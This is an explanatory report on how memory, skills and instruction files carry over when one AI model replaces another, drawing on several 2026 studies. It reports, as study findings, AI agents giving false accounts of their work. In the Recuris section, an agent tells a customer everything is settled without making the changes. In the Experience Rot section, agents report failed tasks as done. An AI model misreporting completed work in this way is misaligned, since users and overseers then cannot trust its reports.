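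The penalty for reading another model's notes is far larger here than the 1.7 points in the Llama and Qwen data. It isn't clear why. These notes were fragments from the middle of a single question, and the models that wrote them were instructed not to state the answer. Each set also had only 34 questions. The results apply more to a system that passes one task between several models than to a memory store built up over a year. One result is relevant to upgrades, because a successor is always new to the translators. When Yang and colleagues swapped in up to six such models, with only a profile for each, the system still beat both alternatives they tested, at every step on one dataset and at most steps on another.

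*MIGRO* takes the second approach and avoids summarising. It stores the original records exactly and keeps a compressed, approximate index for finding them. When a question arrives, an interface made for the current model selects records and converts them into input it can process. Replacing the model means replacing the interface, but the records don't change.

The experiments used LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations. In one chain across three model families, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model built a memory store and scored 54.1 with it. The store then passed to Mistral 7B, which scored 45.7, and to Phi, which scored 49.8. The drop from Qwen to Mistral reflects Mistral's ability as a reader rather than a loss in the handover, because Mistral scored 45.2 when the researchers used it to rebuild the memory from the full history. Phi also did about equally well with the inherited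 and the rebuilt store (49.7 in each case). When Mistral inherited the memory of half a history and wrote the rest itself, it scored 45.1, almost the same as after a full rebuild.

Another chain stayed within the Qwen family and moved to successively larger models, which is closer to what a vendor does. The researchers also ran this chain with two other memory systems, PlugMem and Mem0. Mem0 saves short extracted facts. The table compares the final 32-billion-parameter model's score with a memory store it built itself to its score with the store that the 4-billion-parameter model started.

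| Memory system | Store built by the 32B model | Store inherited from the 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| MIGRO | 61.83 | 62.33 |
| Mem0 | 57.16 | 57.17 |
| PlugMem | 44.66 | 49.15 |

None of the three did worse with inherited memory, even though the model that wrote it was an eighth the size of the model that used it. The scores come from separate experiments whose settings may differ, so the small gaps mean little. Still, they suggest that the 13.3-point loss won't occur with every upgrade.

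The third approach concerns problem-solving advice rather than facts. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first showed that such advice can transfer badly. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model notes that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had distilled from its own solutions.

| Memory given to the 7B model | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 42.7% |
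| Its own notes | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| The 32B model's notes | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| MemCollab | 67.0% | 74.4% |

The larger model's notes lowered scores on both tests below those without memory. The programming result is less certain than it looks, because the score without memory varied by about five points between runs. On two other benchmarks, the larger model's notes helped slightly. Chang and colleagues think such notes mix useful methods with habits specific to one model.

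Their remedy is to have both models attempt the same task and compare the attempts. A summarising model then writes a rule that says what to do and which mistake to avoid. The system labels each rule with the type of task and the two models involved, and later retrieves only rules that match the current task and model. The 32-billion-parameter model also benefited, and its score in mathematics rose from 63.8% to 73.8%. Part of the gain comes from comparing attempts, even without a second model. When the 7-billion-parameter model compared two of its own attempts, it reached 73.3% in programming, but only 58.4% in mathematics.

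In all of Chang and colleagues' plain transfers, a weaker model read notes written by a stronger one. An upgrade usually does the reverse, and they did not test a strong model on a weaker one's unfiltered notes. The remedy also requires both models to work on the same tasks, so a firm would have to run it before retiring its old model.

### Tests with newer models

Goyal and Ray tested two models with fewer than ten billion parameters, using scripted facts and histories short enough for either model to read in full. The models came from different families, whereas a vendor normally replaces a model with a newer one of its own. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with frontier models.

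The closest test of this is an experiment by Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* They had three commercial models write memory stores from the LoCoMo conversations, then tested those three and a fourth on 1,540 questions with every store. All four are among their makers' lighter models.

| Reader | GPT-5.6 Luna's store | Gemini 3 Flash's store | DeepSeek V4 Flash's store |
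|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.8% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.2% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 93.3% | 91.2% | 90.1% |

Three of the models also wrote memory stores. Using another model's store instead of their own lowered their scores by at most 0.4 points, and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher with either of the other two models' stores than with its own. Fu and colleagues ran each combination once and used another model to judge the answers, so differences this small could easily be noise.

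Unlike the notes that Llama and Qwen wrote, their system also keeps the original conversations and links every summary back to them, so a reader that finds a gap can check the source. When Fu and colleagues cut off that access in a separate test with GPT-6 Luna, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 80.3%. A product that saves only summaries may therefore show larger differences between writers than this table does, even with current models.

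## What a stronger model gains from skills a weaker model wrote

A fact such as a project's budget is about equally useful to any model that can read it. But a skill is a way of doing something, and a stronger model may already have a better way. Agents have saved their own working code for reuse since Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft. After an upgrade, the saved procedures are used by a different model, usually one that is better at the job.

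Suppose the online shop's new model opens the old model's deployment skill. Several things could happen:

- The skill contains a warning about a mistake that the new model makes only now and then. The new model might never have written that warning itself, because it so rarely runs into the problem.
- The skill describes a sound procedure that the old model often botched, and the new model carries it out properly.
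- The skill saves a search. It gives the server's name and the command that works, which the new model would otherwise have to find by trial.
- The skill is redundant, because the new model would have taken the same steps anyway.
- The skill imposes a worse method, such as skipping the confirmation prompt.

There is some evidence for each of these, all of it from ordinary tasks.

### Mistakes that the stronger model rarely makes

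The most direct weak-to-strong comparison uses scripts for short vertical dramas, which people watch on their phones. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned to write them from professional scripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced each episode to a plot outline with no dialogue, and Sonnet rewrote the episode from the outline. Gemini then listed the differences between Sonnet's version and the professional's, and Sonnet used the list to edit a library of short rule cards. One rule limits a standoff to three turns of dialogue before something physical happens.

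Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, went through the same kind of training and produced its own library. Each library came from five series. Opus then wrote each of 385 episodes from six unseen series three times, once with an empty library, once with its own and once with Sonnet's.

| Measure | Empty library | Opus's own | Sonnet's | Professional scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot conflicts per 1,000 words | 2.59 | 3.17 | 3.64 | 3.47 |
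| Dramatic words per episode | 8.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Lines a camera cannot film, per episode (lower is better) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Episodes that open on a conflict | 68% | 74% | 79% | 59% |
| Episodes in which key props get used | 56% | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Episodes that end on a hard cut | 46% | 73% | 68% | 62% |

Opus did better with Sonnet's library than with its own on five of the six measures, and all five differences were statistically significant. On dramatic words, Opus did slightly worse with its own library than with an empty one.

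Li and colleagues think that the training teaches a model mainly about the mistakes it makes. Sonnet kept getting the basics wrong, so its library filled up with firm general rules, many of them numerical. It had 0.67 numerical rules per thousand characters, compared with 0.13 in Opus's library. Sonnet also revised each card a median of 19 times, compared with 4 for Opus. Opus made few basic mistakes and wrote more about particular genres. This genre-specific material made up 63% of the text in its library and 43% in Sonnet's. On this account, Opus still occasionally gets the basics wrong, and only Sonnet's library has rules that prevent these mistakes.

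Another comparison supports the emphasis on mistakes. When Sonnet wrote rules straight from twenty series of professional scripts, without attempting the episodes first, it produced 131 cards and episode structure did not improve. When it trained on the same scripts by learning from its own failed attempts, it produced only 23 cards, and the share of episodes ending on a hard cut rose from 34% to 67%.

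The one exception in the table, hard-cut endings, also fits the explanation. Opus was fairly weak at these without a library, so its own training concentrated on them. But the gap of about five points between its two libraries was not statistically significant, and hard cuts were the least stable measure. When Li and colleagues tested Sonnet's larger library after each of three passes through the training scripts, the gains in hard cuts were 29, 21 and 33 points. The exception may therefore be partly due to when training happened to stop.

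Sonnet's library didn't have the same advantage with every model that used it. Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, did better with its own library on plot conflicts and hard cuts, and better with Sonnet's on dramatic words. There was no clear difference on the other three measures.

The measures count writing habits, and more of a habit isn't always better. Professionals open 59% of their episodes on a conflict, while Opus with Sonnet's library does so in 79%, which may just make the scripts more formulaic. In a blind test, five readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, preferred scripts written with a trained library to those written with an empty one in 49 of 75 comparisons. That supports having a library, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer the scripts Opus writes with Sonnet's rules to those it writes with its own.

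### A record of mistakes needs a correction

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the weakest model's experience does not yield the most useful skill, although we would expect it to if mistakes make good teaching material.

In the main study by Huang and colleagues, five models wrote skills and six used them, each using only skills drawn from its own attempts. The study covered five domains: household tasks in a text simulation, spreadsheets, coding, web search and tool calling. For a smaller transfer test, the researchers gave all six models two of the spreadsheet skills, both written by GPT-5.4-mini. One was drawn from the attempts of GPT-5.4, the best of the six at spreadsheets, and the other from those of Qwen3.5-9B, the worst.

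The skill from GPT-5.4's attempts raised every model's score, by between 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points, and where it helped, the gains were modest. One model wrote both skills, so the difference probably comes from the attempts rather than the quality of the writing. Using a separate writer also makes the test different from a normal upgrade, in which the old model both did the work and wrote the notes. The test used only one skill from each source, so either could be unrepresentative.

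Without a skill, Qwen3.5-9B completes under 14% of the spreadsheet tasks and GPT-5.4 about 37%, so the weaker model's record contains few examples of success. To test whether this shortage matters, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write skills from five mixtures of successful and failed attempts. Skills written from failures alone were consistently the worst. The best mixture was mostly successes for coding but mostly failures for household tasks, where a failed attempt often reveals an action that the simulation does not allow.

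In the screenwriting study, every mistake was paired with a professional's version of the same episode, whereas Qwen3.5-9B's failures had no comparable example beside them. This would explain why a weak model's errors helped in one study and hurt in the other, though the two are too different for a firm conclusion. The shop's deployment skill has a better chance of helping than it might seem, since the old model wrote it after a release that worked.

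### Steps that a model knows about and leaves out

A stronger model can also fail at things it knows how to do. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, using simulated customer service in which an agent handles returns, exchanges and flight bookings under a company's rules. An attempt succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state.

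Yu, Wu and colleagues' system, Recuris, learned from the failures of Doubao-2.0-Pro, which they describe as a mid-sized model. An agent built on Claude Code read the records of those failures and wrote fixes, and a test on separate tasks determined which ones were kept. The resulting package contained skills, rules for tracking progress and checks on completed work. The researchers then gave it unchanged to frontier models. The package was based on a weaker model's experience, but Doubao did not write it.

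| Model | Retail, alone | Retail, with package | Airline, alone | Airline, with package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-2.0-Pro (source) | 58.1% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 76.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.4% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.5% | 78.3% | 86.5% | 85.0% |

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case of a stronger model gaining from the skills. In retail, it started 14 points above the source model and gained nearly 16 more. GPT-5.6 Sol gained slightly more than Opus 5, but it started level with the source model, so it was hardly the stronger model there. Gemini 3.7 Flash's gain in retail was not statistically significant.

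The retail scores cover all 114 tasks, including 28 that the researchers used to build and screen the package, so part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks. On the other 86, Doubao still gained 9 to 17 points over the starting package with nearly every version they tried.

To find out which part of the package mattered, Yu, Wu and colleagues removed parts of it and reran the retail tasks with Doubao. Skills alone added 2.0 points, which was within the range of chance, while progress tracking alone added 23.9. The tracker lists what the customer has asked for and marks an item as done only when a tool's output confirms it. Without it, Doubao often reached an agreement with the customer and then stopped. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a return and an exchange, and the agent replied that everything was settled but made neither change. Doubao made no changes to the database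 in 42% of the cases that required one, compared with 16% with the full package.

Doubao usually found the information it needed, performing roughly nine in ten of the required look-ups with or without the package. So the package mostly supplied a checklist. The frontier models probably benefited for the same reason, although Yu, Wu and colleagues tested the package's parts separately only on Doubao. Citing Opus 5's 16-point gain as the value of inherited skills in the narrow sense would be a mistake.

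How the skills were delivered also mattered. Doubao completed 65.6% of the tasks when it had the skills in its input on every turn and decided for itself when to apply them. It completed 83.6% when the harness supplied the relevant skill, alongside the tracker, just as Doubao was about to change the database.

Sonnet made a similar mistake in the screenwriting study. In its reasoning about a divorce scene, it noted that the episode should center on a wife taking off her wedding ring while her husband isn't looking. But after the ring hit the table, it wrote five more shots in which the husband notices. With a rule card on endings, it began with the same idea and stopped at the ring.

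### What a model can't know in advance

A skill contains some information about the model's environment. A stronger model can't work out by reasoning alone which command hangs on the shop's server, but it could find out with a few experiments.

Huang and colleagues found an example when they compared GPT-5.4's spreadsheet work with and without skills. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 often wrote a formula into the answer cell. That is good practice in an office, but the test did not reliably turn formulas into values. With a skill, the model more often calculated the answer in Python and wrote the result into the cell. It could already do both, and the skill made it more likely to use the method that worked in the test.

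A model that can experiment freely may need less of this help. Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet test in Claude Code and Codex, where the model works interactively with its tools. The average gain across twelve pairings fell to 0.4 points. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 completed 53.5% of the tasks in Codex, compared with 37.2% in the simpler setup. Skills that GPT-5.4-mini wrote raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points in the simpler setup but lowered it by 5.5 in Codex. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but a plausible explanation is that the agent could now discover much of the skill's content for itself, while the less suitable advice still got in the way.

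There is less evidence than one might expect that an inherited skill saves a strong model time. With Recuris, Doubao used about 101,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) for each success, down from 116,000, because more of its attempts succeeded. But each attempt became longer, rising from 67,000 tokens to 84,000. To show that a skill shortens the search, a tester would have to compare the time or tokens used on tasks that the new model completes both with and without the skill.

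### When there is nothing left to gain

Even good skills add little when a model already scores near the top of a test. Opus 5 completed 89.5% of the airline tasks without the package and gained one point with it. In Huang and colleagues' household tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6% without a skill, and the five skills written for it changed that score by between −1.2 and +0.8 points.

This kind of ceiling is a limit of the test. Opus 5 might gain a good deal from the same package on harder airline requests, and a flat result at 90% isn't evidence against that.

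A model with room to improve may still gain little from a skill package. In retail, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash started within about a point of each other, yet the package added 15.6 points for one and 4.8 for the other. The gain seems to depend on whether the new model still makes the mistakes that the skill addresses. Yu, Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested the airline packages on unseen tasks with Doubao itself. Nearly all the failures worth repairing had been used to build and screen the packages, so few remained among the unseen tasks, and the gains there were too small to distinguish from chance.

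For the shop, how the new model fails is therefore more informative than how often it fails. If its failed deployments look like the old model's, the old skill will probably help. If they fail for new reasons, the skill won't help on those tasks, even if the score leaves a lot of room for improvement.

### When the skill gets in the way

Huang and colleagues found negative transfer in a quarter of their pairings, with rates of 13% in spreadsheets and coding and 47% in household tasks. Strong models were affected too. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 70.0% of the spreadsheet tasks without a skill and 66.5% with one that Qwen3.5-35B had written.

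The best account of how a skill does harm comes from studying weaker models that use skills written by a stronger one. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the same skill for household tasks in concise, moderate and detailed versions. The two largest models did best with the detailed version and the smallest with the moderate one. The 8-billion-parameter model completed 32.1% of the tasks without a skill, and every version lowered its score.

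Yu, Zhu and colleagues read through that model's attempts and found that, without the skills, it tended to solve tasks with a short, direct series of actions. The skills led it to deliberate and explore unnecessarily. The advice may have been sound, but it displaced a habit that worked better for that model. A stronger model could have the same problem with an inherited skill, since one would hope an upgrade brings good, direct habits.

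Having a much stronger model rewrite the skills did not fix this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received a description of each Qwen3 model's strengths and weaknesses and adapted the skills to that model in one attempt. On a simulated shopping site, all four Qwen3 models then did worse than with no skills. The smallest model's score fell from 23.0% to 19.2%, and the largest's from 6.6% to 3.6%.

The MASA (model-aware skill alignment) system adds feedback. DeepSeek rewrites a skill, the Qwen3 model tries it, and the system keeps the versions that raise the Qwen3 model's score. With these skills, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 57.9% of the household tasks, and all four models improved on the shopping site. DeepSeek wrote the skills each time, so the improvement came from testing them on the model that would use them.

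A skill can also describe a method that a weaker model cannot carry out. In Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks, some skills led Qwen3.5-9B to edit the workbook in place instead of rewriting whole tables. Editing in place preserves the workbook's structure better but takes more steps, and the model made more errors carrying them out. A stronger model might well manage those steps, so a skill that didn't work for the model that wrote it may still be useful to a stronger one.

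### Whether weaker models gain more

This table uses Huang and colleagues' results to check whether skills help weak models most, as seems natural since weak models have the most to learn. For each domain, it takes the models with the highest and lowest scores without a skill and gives the average effect of the five skills written for each.

| Domain | Highest scorer without a skill | Average gain (points) | Lowest scorer without a skill | Average gain (points) |
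|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro (87.6%) | −0.2 | Qwen3.5-9B (36.1%) | −1.7 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 (37.2%) | +9.7 | Qwen3.5-9B (13.7%) | +1.5 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 (68.4%) | +2.9 | Qwen3.5-9B (33.3%) | +0.4 |
| Web search | Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.0%) | −1.0 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (14.9%) | +5.3 |
| Tool calling | Qwen3.5-35B (57.6%) | +1.3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (41.2%) | +4.9 |

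The weaker model gained more in web search and tool calling, and the stronger model gained more in the other three domains. Each model's skills came from its own attempts, so the table reflects both how well a model uses skills and how useful its attempts were as a source of them.

Recuris avoids that complication because every model received the same package, but its results are no more consistent. In retail, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 13.4 points, while three larger ones gained two points or less. The order was nearly reversed on SkillFlow, a set of office and data tasks grouped into families that each follow one procedure. The smallest model still completed almost nothing with the package, while two Qwen3.6 models with 27 and 35 billion parameters gained 16.6 and 13.5 points. The 27-billion-parameter model scored higher than Doubao, the source of the package,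 both without the package (42.2% against 34.6%) and with it (58.7% against 51.4%).

On the household tasks, MASA's tailored skills also helped the smallest Qwen3 model least, adding 14 points, compared with 26 to 29 for the other three.

Two effects probably work against each other. A weak model has more failures to fix, but it has to be able to follow the instructions that would fix them. A reminder to finish what the customer asked for is easy to follow, so it can help even a very small model. A ten-step procedure for auditing a warehouse helps only a model that can complete all ten steps. Because upgrades tend to bring models that can follow longer procedures, the old library's more demanding skills may become more valuable after an upgrade, at least where the new model still needs them.

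### Whether anyone can tell by reading the skill

The shop's developer, or the new model, may not be able to tell which skills are worth keeping by reading through the old library. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 151 pairs of skills and asked it to pick the better one in each. The two skills in a pair were for the same model and domain but differed in how much they helped. GPT-5.4 was right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When the skills differed by five points or more, it picked the better one in only 15.8% of cases.

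GPT-5.4's description of a good skill included qualities such as clarity, completeness and a logical structure. Huang and colleagues instead looked for features that the more useful skills shared. Three stood out: explanations of why an attempt fails, specific steps, and lists of risky actions to avoid. One useful spreadsheet skill explained that formulas might not be evaluated and what to do about it, while a less useful one gave general advice about understanding the task before writing code.

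GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 73.8% when it used those three features as a marking guide. Even at that accuracy, it would misjudge about one pair in four. Huang and colleagues derived the guide from pairs in the same study, so it may work less well on unfamiliar skills. An audit that only reads the library, like the Claude Code command that looks for outdated instructions, can find a reference to a file that no longer exists, but it is a poor way to find out whether the new model works better with a skill than without it.

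### Why a model's own library is not an upper limit

A model can do better with skills it did not write than with its own. Opus 4.8 did so in the screenwriting tests, and Huang and colleagues' main study gives further examples. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's score with its own library is the highest it could reach with any library.

Five models, including GPT-5.4, wrote skills from GPT-5.4's attempts, and GPT-5.4 then used them. Its own skill was the most helpful of the five only in coding, and was the least helpful in household tasks and spreadsheets. This is partly because doing a task well and explaining it well are separate abilities. GPT-5.4 was the best model at the spreadsheet tasks, but its spreadsheet skills were the least effective when averaged over all six models that read them. The most effective came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models at spreadsheets.

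A model's own library is also limited by the model's experience. Opus had little reason to write rules against mistakes it seldom made in training. An old library can preserve lessons that the new model would need a long time, or an unlucky failure, to learn. MASA's gains suggest that a library revised and tested on the new model may be better than either the old library or the new model's own.

A stronger model can gain much more from a weaker model's skill than from its own. GPT-5.4 completed 37.2% of the spreadsheet tasks without a skill and 41.5% with the skill it wrote from its own attempts. It completed 51.8% with a skill that Flash-Lite wrote from those same attempts.

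## Instructions and past habits that no longer fit

A store that has been in use for a year contains instructions that suited an older model or older tools. The shop's one-file-at-a-time rule is one of them, and a newer model that no longer needs the rule will probably still follow it.

### What vendors advise developers to remove

OpenAI and Anthropic tell ordinary users that carry-over is a benefit, but their advice to developers is more cautious. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting "with a fresh baseline instead of carrying over every instruction" from an older prompt. It advises developers to write the shortest prompt that still does what the product requires, then adjust it using representative examples. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found it interesting that OpenAI recommends starting from scratch rather than trusting prompts optimised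 for earlier models.

According to OpenAI, older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed more help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, the same steps can add noise, narrow the range of solutions the model considers, or make its answers mechanical. OpenAI suggests describing the desired result and letting the model choose the steps, unless the exact steps matter.

Emphatic wording can also cause problems with newer models. Developers often wrote ALWAYS, NEVER or "must" to get older models to comply, but GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly. OpenAI recommends keeping those words for requirements that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. Suppose the shop's file says to ALWAYS run all the tests after each edit. A model that often forgot the instruction would have run them about as much as the developer wanted, but a more literal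 model runs the whole suite even after fixing a typo in a comment.

More literal models can also expose gaps in old instructions. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than their predecessors did, and warns that customers who want the older models' "above and beyond" behavior may now have to ask for it. Instruction files written for the older models won't include that request, because those models went further without being asked.

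Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule was to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic accepted that this rule would sometimes be wrong because older models' comments were often incorrect. It replaced the rule with an instruction to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also dropped repeated instructions, which earlier models sometimes needed, and tool-use examples, which it found limited the newest models to a narrow set of approaches.

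"No measurable loss" is evidence that most of the old prompt had become unnecessary, but not that it was lowering scores. Anthropic gives no figures for individual rules. It does report that when instructions conflict, Claude usually works out what the user wants but has to think harder first.

References to tools are easier to check. Between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic renamed its text-editing tool and told developers to remove any code that used its undo command. A skill that relied on that command to reverse a bad edit would now call a command that no longer exists, which should at least produce an error.

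### Whether instruction files help in the first place

An outdated instruction file can do much harm only if models follow it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four coding agents. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench, a standard set of real software issues, and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents worked with no file, a model-generated one or, on the new tasks, the developers' own.

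Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The developers' files helped every agent a little except Claude Code. But files of both kinds made the agents take more steps, as the results for the new tasks show:

| Model | Steps, no file | Steps, developers' file | Cost, no file | Cost, developers' file |
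|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.3 | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 | 46.6 | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.5 | 32.8 | $0.13 | $0.15 |

The agents followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. GPT-5.1 mini even searched for instruction files that were already in its input and reread them.

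In one side experiment, GPT-5.1 mini and the Qwen model used files that stronger models had generated. Success was 2% higher on SWE-bench and 3% lower on the new tasks than with files they had generated themselves. It seems to have mattered little which model wrote the file.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models on fewer tasks, taken from three projects with well-written instruction files.

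| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences could easily be due to chance, but with only 17 tasks, the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Khatri's analysis of the attempts that nearly passed is more informative. The agents had made engineering mistakes, such as choosing the wrong design, and giving them the project's real instruction file never turned a near miss into a pass.

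The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and this line did seem to save time. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average working time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. These results come from five tasks and were not statistically significant. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files reduced running time and output length.

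Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri compared a file tuned to an old model with one tuned to its successor, so the effect of a bad fit is still unmeasured. Their results suggest that the shop's one-file rule is more likely to slow the new model than to make it fail. On a test with a tight limit on steps or spending, the delay could lower its score.

A firm that chose its test tasks to suit the old model may also need new ones after an upgrade. In Khatri's results, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were borderline for only one of them, meaning that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The other agent always passed or always failed each of these tasks, so they could hardly show whether instructions helped it.

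### Habits that outlast the tools

Stores also contain records of what worked before. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent with such a record behaves when its tools change without notice. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other.

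Agents in two groups first completed a task on one version of a service, then received a similar task on either the same version (valid experience) or the other one (out-of-date experience). A third group received only the second task. The services accepted outdated requests without an error and ignored fields they didn't recognise. Agents could search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored. Six models took part in 12,624 episodes, most of which included both tasks.

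In the version with incomplete documentation, the agent could learn that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is highest. The earlier request included this information, but the final one didn't. Agents succeeded in 63% of the final tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% with out-of-date experience.

Most of the failures would have been invisible to a user because the agent reported the task as done. With incomplete documentation, it did this in 92% of the failed runs that followed out-of-date experience, compared with 347 of 348 such runs with complete documentation.

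Complete documentation didn't solve the problem, because at most 6% of experienced agents searched it before making a change. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 49% of the time. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

Success depended on checking the result afterwards. In one set of 350 runs with out-of-date experience and complete documentation, agents that used the old form and then looked at what the service had stored succeeded in 94 of 97 cases. Agents that used the old form without looking failed in 183 of 184. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every time and succeeded in 93% of tasks with out-of-date experience and incomplete documentation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling almost never checked, and succeeded in 1% or fewer.

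In those runs, the earlier task was still in the conversation. A new model more often inherits a file, so Xu and colleagues' comparison of storage methods is closer to what happens in an upgrade. In that comparison, the documentation was complete, but the final task needed a detail from the earlier task, such as who sits on a review panel.

| Where the experience was stored | Success, valid | Success, out of date |
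|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% |
| Retrieved notes | 96% | 76% |
| Skill (a script and a note) | 91% | 61% |

Written notes did less damage than the conversation, and agents with notes searched the documentation more often. Without memory, agents succeeded in only 3–10% of these tasks. Out-of-date memory was therefore far better than no memory when it held something the agent couldn't find elsewhere.

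**This study changed the tools but used the same model for both tasks in each episode.** The fall to 23% therefore doesn't estimate what happens when a new model inherits an old one's notes. If the tools stay the same through an upgrade, the notes about them are still correct, and the results for valid experience are the better guide. The risk arises when a release changes the tools along with the model, as happened with the text editor, or when the notes were already out of date before the upgrade.

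It is also uncertain whether a model would copy another model's past actions as readily as its own. An experiment with histories that the researchers wrote provides partial evidence. When such a history showed an outdated call and no check, the success rate was 58%, compared with 46% after the agent's own earlier task. Models evidently copy calls they never made, though perhaps a little less readily than their own.

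Success rose to 88% when the invented history showed the agent checking the stored result. The agents copied the check along with the call, and 84% of them checked their own work, compared with 30% after a task they had done themselves. The gap between success with valid and with out-of-date experience fell from 54 points to 11. A tester who includes such a check in a sample history could therefore miss about four-fifths of the problem. The copying may also help in some upgrades, since records from an old model that habitually checked its work might lead the new one to check too.

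Warning agents with a version number and a notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. A system prompt instruction to read the documentation first lowered it to 29%, because agents followed the instruction only for the earlier task. Placing the same instruction next to the final request raised success to 99%, but only when the documentation contained the answer. Telling agents to check the stored result raised success to 91% when the documentation was complete and to 69% when it was not. This approach took more than twice as many calls to the model as a task where the agent's experience was still valid.

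### When an old skill and a new one cover the same job

After an upgrade, the new model might write its own deployment skill while the old skill stays in the library. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, studied what models do with two skills for the same job. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as writing bug reports and commit messages (short notes that describe a change to code). Each skill had six rules and a worked example. In each pair, one rule contradicted a rule in the other skill, but most of the other rules were compatible.

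Seven models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when it was the only one loaded. When a second skill for the same job was also loaded, the figure fell to 61–62% for all seven. Adding a skill for an unrelated job made no difference, so the extra length wasn't the cause. In 45–78% of outputs, the model followed every rule unique to one skill and dropped every rule unique to the other, including those that conflicted with nothing.

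The worked examples caused most of this, because models imitated the format of one example and ignored the other. When both skills ended with a single example that satisfied both sets of rules, takeovers fell to between 1% and 15% of outputs on the six models tested this way. Telling the model which skill had priority didn't bring back the dropped rules.

Razmara and colleagues wrote the pairs for the test, so neither skill was older than the other, and the strongest models they tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B. The difference between models is still relevant to upgrades, since GPT-4.1 followed the first-listed skill in 77% of takeovers and Phi-4-mini in only 3%. If the shop already has two deployment skills, a new model might start following the one the old model ignored, even though nobody has edited either. Instruction files carry a similar risk. Anthropic says Claude may pick arbitrarily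 between two contradictory instructions.

The best remedy was to merge the skills into a single file. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that file, all seven models followed 96–99% of the rules that could be satisfied together. Models that merged the skills themselves followed 71–95% of them.

### Whether the new model should rewrite what it inherits

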